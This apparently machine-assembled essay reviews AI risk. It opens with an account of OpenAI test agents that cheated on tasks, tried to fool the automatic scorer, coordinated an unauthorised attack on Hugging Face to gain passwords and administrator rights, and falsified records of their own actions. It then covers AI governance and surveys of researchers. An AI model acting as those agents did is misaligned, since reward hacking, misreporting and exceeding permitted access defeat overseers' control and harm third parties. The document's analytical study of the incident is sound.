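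The trouble began when agents could not finish their tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness, so they looked for a way to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas early coverage by Fortune (2026) had described a search for answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check whether agents had used the intended weakness, so the attack gained them nothing.

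Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their "peers". One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO". A few refused to take part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the board.

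The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained falsification, all of it small-scale. When agents gave a reason, they said they wanted to fool the automatic scorer and did not mention people.

OpenAI attributed the behaviour to four patterns: reward hacking, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It found that an earlier training run had increasingly rewarded agents for probing their surroundings for ways to cheat. The company had also left out protections it applies to its public products. In a later test, the usual ChatGPT software and instructions made the model over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems.

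OpenAI adds that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

The outside investigation supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did much more strongly than its account of why they did it. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, could not run the main model themselves, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

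### Early predictions and engineering failures

There is a strong case that the Hugging Face incident was an engineering failure. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security problem in July did not know how serious this was. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from IANS, a firm that advises companies on security, emphasises such missed warnings. Better isolation and monitoring might have prevented the incident, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

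Poor isolation explains why the agents succeeded, but not why they searched for weaknesses and shared what they found, which most software does not do. No one had told them to gather passwords or administrator rights. They did so because such access helps with many tasks, as Omohundro predicted in 2008. In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found no public example of a misaligned system seeking power, but this incident is at least a limited one.

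The incident also weakens Drexler's argument that systems with small, bounded tasks have no use for extra resources. Each agent had a narrow task with a clear end, but when the task was impossible and nothing rewarded the agent for giving up, more access always seemed worth having. The incident fits Wiener's fear that operators would find out too late, since OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until a week after it had ended.

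Other parts of the early argument gain less support. The agents did not protect themselves as Omohundro's chess robot would, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs. This does not refute Omohundro, because survival was only a means to the robot's goal, and an agent that shares a goal with hundreds of others can sacrifice itself for that goal. The investigators found no sign of a hidden long-term plan of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described, though they had limited means of looking for one.

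One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. How serious the warning is depends on why the agents sought access. Penalising this kind of cheating should remove most of it if they had learned a habit of probing because training rewarded it. But if they can work out that access helps with almost any hard task, they may find methods that no one has thought to penalise.

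## Governance research and the policy record

Some of the failures behind the Hugging Face incident were organisational, and governance researchers look for rules and incentives that would make such failures less likely. Few people did this work in the field's early years, but by 2025 almost half of the field's estimated headcount did.

### From strategic questions to a research agenda

Early governance work was conceptual. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate all the others, and whether people should try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. A year earlier, Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman had modelled a race between teams in the report "Racing to the Precipice". Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the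 chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety.

In the model, each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score wins. Suppose team A has a capability of 0.5 and team B has 0.4. If both take full precautions, a safety level of 1, A wins with −0.5 against B's −0.6, and there is no risk. If B cuts its safety to 0.85, its score rises to −0.45, so B wins with a 15% chance of disaster, and A now has a reason to cut its own safety. The danger grows with the number of teams, the hostility between them and, more surprisingly, how much they know about one another's capabilities. The model assumes that safety always slows a team down, so it can't measure how much safety real companies would give up to win.

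In 2018, two reports widened the subject. One of them, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), looked at how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI over roughly the next five years. Its 26 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They expected more convincing phishing and fake videos, among other things. The misuse recorded by the end of 2024 fits these forecasts well.

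The other report, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), was a research agenda by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who led the new Centre for the Governance of AI at FHI. It explains that safety researchers study how to build AI, while governance researchers study the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. Dafoe asks readers to imagine a company that believes a big push could give it superhuman abilities in areas such as persuasion or hacking within 6 to 24 months. The company, its government and its rivals would all need advice that nobody had prepared.

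Dafoe listed four ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could make a dictatorship permanent. A shift in military power could tempt a country to start a war. Developers could build superhuman systems with the wrong goals, which he thought more likely if they were racing. Constant competition could force everyone to give up what they value to avoid falling behind. He treated all four as externalities, harms that fall mostly on people other than those who cause them, so developers have too little reason to prevent them.

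Dafoe called scholarly attention to these questions "negligible". In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he said almost a dozen people worked at the centre. *GovAI Annual Report 2018* (Dafoe, 2018) described the field as in its infancy. These remarks apply to governance research on extreme risks, the subject of his agenda. Lawyers and ethics researchers were already writing about wider questions of AI governance, such as privacy, discrimination and liability.

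### The public statements of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, but no leading company paused. Timnit Gebru and other ethics researchers replied that the letter's focus on hypothetical future risks distracted from the harms AI was already causing.

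In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning. The statement proposed no policy, which made it much easier to sign than the pause letter. The signatures are good evidence that many prominent researchers took the risk seriously, but they don't show what those researchers were willing to do about it.

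Governments responded quickly in 2023. The White House obtained voluntary safety promises from leading companies in July and September, and an executive order in October required developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. In November, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised AI's potential for catastrophic harm.

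### Why chips are easier to govern than software

A government that wants to control AI development needs something it can observe and restrict. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) argued that computing power suits this purpose better than data or algorithms.

Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. Nvidia's H100 chips come in units of eight, and each unit draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Such a cluster needs an industrial building, a large power connection and permits.

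The owner of a chip can exclude people from using it. A cloud company can disconnect a customer, and two customers can't use the same capacity at the same time. An algorithm is different because anyone who has downloaded it can copy it with almost no effort. The American government tried to restrict access to an encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Finally, compute is easy to count. The number of operations in a training run is roughly

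chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds.

Suppose a company has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 40% of that speed. At 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, the cluster would take about 145 days to reach the executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A regulator who knows the size of a cluster can therefore work out which training runs its owner could complete in a given time.

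The concentrated supply chain for advanced chips makes it more practical to regulate AI through computing power. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. Regulators could keep an international register of chips, require cloud companies to report large customers, or require several parties to approve a risky training run. Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which of these measures were desirable.

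They did agree that regulating the use of finished models would not be enough. Running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and thieves could steal a model that its developer never released. A model can also be dangerous before any customer uses it, while it is inside the company and may have access to private code.

Compute governance has several weaknesses. Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing, and monitoring their work could expose private information and trade secrets. Control over chips also gives whoever has it a great deal of power. Compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and better algorithms make a fixed threshold less useful. If efficiency trebled every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 10²⁵ two years later.

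DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released in December 2024, competed with leading American models after a training run of roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 3% of the American reporting threshold. However, DeepSeek's founder had said that the company's main difficulty was American restrictions on chip exports rather than money. Restricting chip exports can evidently slow a developer without keeping its models far behind.

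### Promises tied to capabilities

Companies also wrote their own rules. Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In each, the company names dangerous abilities, such as giving a person with basic scientific training serious help in making a biological weapon, tests its models for them, and promises stronger safeguards once a model comes close to having them. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing training if it could not put the safeguards in place.

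People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can support the same promise, because it requires little of a company unless a model reaches the threshold. But the company chooses the threshold, runs the test, judges the result and can rewrite the policy. The promise also depends on tests that can miss an ability. Anthropic dealt with this in May 2025 by applying its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold. That puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, where it belongs if the possible harm is very large.

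A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear power and offshore oil platforms require operators to provide one. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments that an AI developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, and that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

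In November 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute published a template for arguing that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, using hacking as its example. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks that stand in for each one, and shows that the model fails them even when testers try hard to make it succeed. A critic can challenge any step, for example by naming a kind of attack that the list omits. As models become more capable, developers can no longer use this argument, and other arguments for safety rely on much less mature research.

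A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

Independent auditors could guard against such complacency if they have enough access. Buolamwini and Gebru could audit face classifiers just by sending them photographs, but checking whether a model hides its abilities may require retraining it, examining its internal activity and reading the company's records. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits need this deeper access. An auditor who depends on the company for access and payment may also hesitate to publish unfavorable findings.

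### The missing tools

Many of these proposals depended on techniques that did not exist. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) sorted the gaps by the abilities people would need.

| Ability | Purpose | Example of an open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Judge what a system can do and how it affects society | Making evaluations reliable |
| Access | Let outsiders study models and data | Protecting privacy while they do so |
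| Verification | Check what developers claim | Confirming what computation a chip has performed |
| Security | Protect models and chips from theft or tampering | Making models hard to modify for harmful purposes |
| Operationalisation | Turn legal aims into technical requirements | Correcting a model that is already in use |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Follow AI development as a whole | Predicting future abilities and their effects |

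Verification matters most for agreements between rivals. Two countries that promised to limit training runs would each want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want to reveal its models. Without a way to check workloads confidentially, each could use compute governance to confirm how many chips the other had, but not what it did with them.

The aims can also conflict. Giving researchers more access to models makes theft easier, and hardware that reports dangerous training runs could also help a government spy on legitimate users. Reuel and colleagues do not claim that all the problems have solutions. They also distinguish this research from AI safety, because it aims to support rules rather than to make systems safer directly. But much of it is empirical or mathematical, so the growth in governance work was partly growth in technical work.

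Laws sometimes require technical tools before the tools are ready. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content, worked well enough to meet policymakers' goals. European law now requires machine-readable marks on such content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

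### Safety institutes, Seoul and the scientific report

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. The British institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce, while the American institute began with about $10 million. In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both institutes depended on the companies' cooperation and could not stop a release.

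Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea set up institutes as well. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes met for the first time in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members. China, which had signed the Bletchley declaration, was not a member.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to publish safety policies before the next summit. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By March 2025, METR had found such policies at 12 companies.

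Governments at Bletchley had also commissioned a scientific report, and Bengio led 75 experts in writing it. The interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit. The experts agreed that general-purpose AI could cause harm through malicious use, through malfunctions and through wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. They disagreed about whether larger models and more data would keep bringing rapid progress or new ideas would be needed. They also disagreed about whether humans might lose control of AI. According to the full report of January 2025, some experts find this implausible, some think it likely, and others think it unlikely but serious enough to need attention.

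The scientific reports gave governments a shared description of the evidence but made no policy recommendations. The consensus process recorded the experts' disagreement over loss of control but could not resolve it, because they mostly disagreed about systems that did not exist yet.

### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. The Commission had proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT, with rules based on how AI is used. It bans some uses, such as scoring people's social behaviour, and sets strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants. Legislators later added duties for developers of general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and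 report serious incidents.

The duties take effect in stages, and a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed some of them in 2026. The dates below come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and the European Commission.

| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on social scoring, manipulative systems and some other practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
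| 2 August 2026 | Powers to enforce those duties, and rules on labelling deepfakes and chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys |

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The missing tools that Reuel and colleagues described were therefore a practical obstacle for this law as well as a research problem.

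### The veto of SB 1047

California's bill SB 1047 addressed only catastrophic harm. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued a developer that ignored these duties, with the largest penalties for mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

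Supporters included Bengio, Hinton and Musk, and Anthropic wrote that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks. Supporters argued that the bill mainly made companies' existing promises to test for these dangers enforceable. The cost threshold also exempted small companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed the bill. They feared that legal risk would drive developers out of the state. They also feared it would stop developers from releasing open models, whose parameters anyone can download and change, because a developer can't control what others do with them. OpenAI added that national security was a matter for the federal government.

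Newsom objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even in harmless uses, and left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. DeepSeek-V3 appeared three months later and would have been far below both thresholds, which supports his point about size. But nobody had shown that it could cause a catastrophe, and if new dangerous abilities usually appear first in the most expensive models, a law covering only those models still gives early protection. His objection about harmless uses reflects a real disagreement over whether to regulate models by size or by use. A rule based on use can't easily deal with a model that escapes its developer's control before anyone has put it to use.

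### What lasted

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In February, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names but continued to test frontier models, for a narrower list of harms than many ethics researchers wanted.

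The companies weakened their promises. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The third version of Anthropic's policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This change is hard to reconcile with the promise that Anthropic and others made in Seoul.

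A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and its rivals don't, less careful companies take the lead, and the pause may not make anyone safer. But when every company reasons this way, nobody stops, which is how the teams in "Racing to the Precipice" end up taking risks that none of them wants. The usual remedy is rules that bind every company.

Europe has the most developed rules of this kind. The European Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Since August 2026, the office has been able to demand information and access to a model, require safety measures, and withdraw a model from the market (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover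 or €15 million, whichever is higher (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

The EU AI Office has a small staff for supervising general-purpose models. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A Pour Demain report, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office.

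In late August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models in use. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests are much more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests.

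The Hugging Face incident exposed a possible gap in the law. OpenAI was still testing the models, and some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the European market. A court may have to decide whether the Act covers such cases. Sastry and colleagues had warned in 2024 about danger from models inside companies, and a law that applies only after a model goes on sale or escapes is poorly suited to preventing that danger.

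American states also passed laws. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety policies and report critical incidents, and protects employees who report dangers. It left out the audits and most of the liability that SB 1047 would have imposed. New York passed a similar law that December. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Illinois now requires safety audits, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors. The veto of SB 1047 therefore delayed regulation and made it milder.

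The federal government preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary system under which officials could examine frontier models before release. On 29 September, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to computer systems, have an internal team check this monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of all these measures.

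Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and the heads of Microsoft and other companies attended the meeting without signing (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*), so each company could choose an auditor and a standard that suit it. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could expose them to antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

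### Evidence of effects

A law or company policy is good evidence of what its writers agreed to, but much weaker evidence of what companies then did, and weaker still of whether anyone became safer.

A few people have checked whether companies keep their promises. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their commitments to the White House. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But the scores rely on what companies disclose, and companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret, so a company that scored zero may have protections it hasn't disclosed.

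Outsiders can more easily check when companies publish safety documentation. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation for the model weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting them. The Seoul text is loose enough to allow both readings, a weakness of many voluntary promises.

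A company that follows its safety policy may have acted the same way without one. Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 followed its policy closely, but the company might have adopted them anyway to protect its reputation. Failures are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI had a safety policy and had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Neither was enough to prevent the attack, but nobody knows how many other incidents they prevented.

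A comparison group would help, as it did when Raji and Buolamwini compared companies named in the first face-recognition audit with companies left out of it. The AI Act allows a similar comparison over time, because the duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that, at the end of that year, more than 30 companies had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues, a higher figure than Virkkunen's. Some may have been within the law, since developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale when the duties began. If most of the others publish summaries soon after receiving a formal request, that will be fairly good evidence that enforcement changes what companies disclose. Researchers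 will need better incident records to find out whether it also makes the models safer.

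## Surveys and interviews of researchers

The experts who wrote the scientific report for governments disagreed about whether people might lose control of AI, but they did not report how many held each view. Surveys provide such counts, and the longest series comes from AI Impacts, the research project that also added up the field's early budgets. Since 2016, it has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will overtake human abilities and how that might turn out. Most of them work on machine learning in general, not on safety.

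### Four surveys since 2016

The first survey went to 1,634 researchers, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), and 352 responded, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The second, in summer 2022, covered authors from NeurIPS and ICML. In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, first released in January 2024, reports the results of the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

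AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says that 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

In all four surveys, researchers answered questions about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They also estimated when machines could take over every occupation. Since 2022, the main question about catastrophe has been how likely AI progress is to wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a "similarly permanent and severe" way.

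| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds of machines doing all tasks | Even odds of machines doing all occupations | Median probability of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21.5% | 2061 | 2136 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

The 2016 figure for extinction comes from a slightly different question, about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes such as extinction.

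The forecast date for AI to perform all tasks barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which time ChatGPT was released. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a similar forecast from a survey in 2012 and 2013, in which the median expert expected the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 50% between 2040 and 2050. That survey had different respondents and questions, so the similarity to the 2023 result may be a coincidence.

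Researchers' forecasts have also shifted in both directions. AI Impacts asked about 18 narrower tasks in 2016, and later respondents expected 15 of them to take longer than the first group did.

### How the wording changes the answers

AI Impacts randomly gives people different versions of the same survey question, which makes the effect of wording easy to measure. In 2023, half of the respondents named the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%, and the other half estimated the chance that it would arrive by fixed dates. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

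The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger. In the 2023 survey, respondents expected machines to become able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task. In the 2024 survey, the gap was 56 years. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. The people asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder, but Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the gap.

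Answers to the questions about catastrophe were also inconsistent. In 2023, some respondents estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Their median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question about AI advances causing such an outcome. The general question should have the higher probability, or at least an equal one, because it includes loss of control along with other causes.

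The share of people who gave at least 10% was 47% for the general version and 51% for the version about control. Because many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, this difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median.

The median's doubling in the fourth survey needs the same caution, because the mean answer to the general question rose much less, from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3%. Portfolio reports that 51% of people gave at least 10% when all three versions of the question were combined, so a small change in the answers could again have moved the median a lot.

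Every respondent in 2023 also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%. It might have been higher if the five probabilities had not had to total 100%. In a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, the median for the same kind of outcome was 2%.

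The press often simplified the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites headlines from January 2024 about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the direct questions covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says nobody knows how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction.

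### Who chooses to answer

Most of the people AI Impacts contacts do not reply, and those who do might be unusually worried. A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people who came to a talk at Harvard a similar question, and their median answer before the event was about 50%.

AI Impacts tries to keep its sample from skewing toward people worried about AI risk by writing to every author it can find, paying respondents (usually $50) and describing the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. The most useful check was to look separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was 5%, the same as for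 all respondents, so a surplus of committed safety researchers can't explain the result.

Some groups responded less often than others. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only around a tenth of the people invited. People who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and thought catastrophe more likely. These differences partly cancel out. AI Impacts cannot measure the opinions of the 85% who did not respond, and the lower response rate in 2024 makes the comparison with 2023 less reliable.

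A larger problem is which people AI Impacts invites. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists about what the field can achieve, since optimists are more likely to join it. The sample probably also includes too few company staff who work on the most capable models, because their employers now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to invite. Panels of risk specialists also include few people from these companies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), nine of the 227 people who stated their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company.

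### What AI researchers worry about

A person can give a catastrophe a 5% or 10% chance and still be more concerned about something else. In the fourth survey, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals.

The figure was even lower in another large survey, which asked an open question. Karanam, of University College London, reports that only 3% of AI researchers in that survey named existential risk as their greatest worry. Researchers mentioned misuse, misinformation and jobs each more often. The survey had a response rate of about 4%, according to AI Impacts, but its result is compatible with the others. Researchers can think an existential catastrophe fairly unlikely, worry more about other problems and still support precautions against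 it.

Researchers who expect danger do not necessarily accept the field's main argument for it. In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers about 11 traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043. The median respondent thought only one of them, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not. In the same survey, 55% said that other people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

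Opinion about safety research has changed more clearly. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in the fourth survey. Surveys are direct evidence of such attitudes because respondents only have to report what they want. The growth in safety papers at the same conferences suggests that some researchers acted on this view.

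Forecasts of extinction are different because respondents have no past cases to learn from. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of people in the fourth survey gave a probability of 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. At least one of these groups must be badly wrong, and the median does not show which. AI Impacts defends the surveys on more modest grounds, arguing that they disprove the claim that nobody who builds AI is worried, and that governments have to rely on somebody's guesses when they decide how strictly to regulate.

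### Experts and superforecasters

Experts may overrate a danger because they chose to study it. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought experts and superforecasters together in a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. Grace and colleagues report the median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

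| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The AI experts' median estimate in the tournament was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median, and the groups still disagreed after months of debate. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two intervals overlap. The experts' 3% is compatible with AI Impacts' 5%, because the tournament did not count disempowerment or anything after 2100.

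Neither side is obviously more credible. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that are settled within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions. The experts know more about the subject, but some of them entered the field because they were already worried.

By 2025, the institute could check the short-term forecasts, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July of that year. Superforecasters were also further off than experts on several AI benchmarks. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the people with the best short-term forecasts were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest.

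Superforecasters who gave a low probability of extinction because AI seemed far from human ability should now raise their estimates. Those who thought society would keep dangerous systems under control have less reason to raise theirs, because a mathematics medal is little evidence about whether society will do so.

On some questions, superforecasters have since come to expect faster AI progress than experts do. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

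The tournament's researchers also found the largest known effect of wording. They gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. A millionfold drop would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that this effect has been seen only once, and that a person who thinks the risk is tiny would write 0% or 1% when asked for a percentage, not 5%. This is a good defence of the 5% median as a record of what people believe, but it doesn't show whether those beliefs are accurate.

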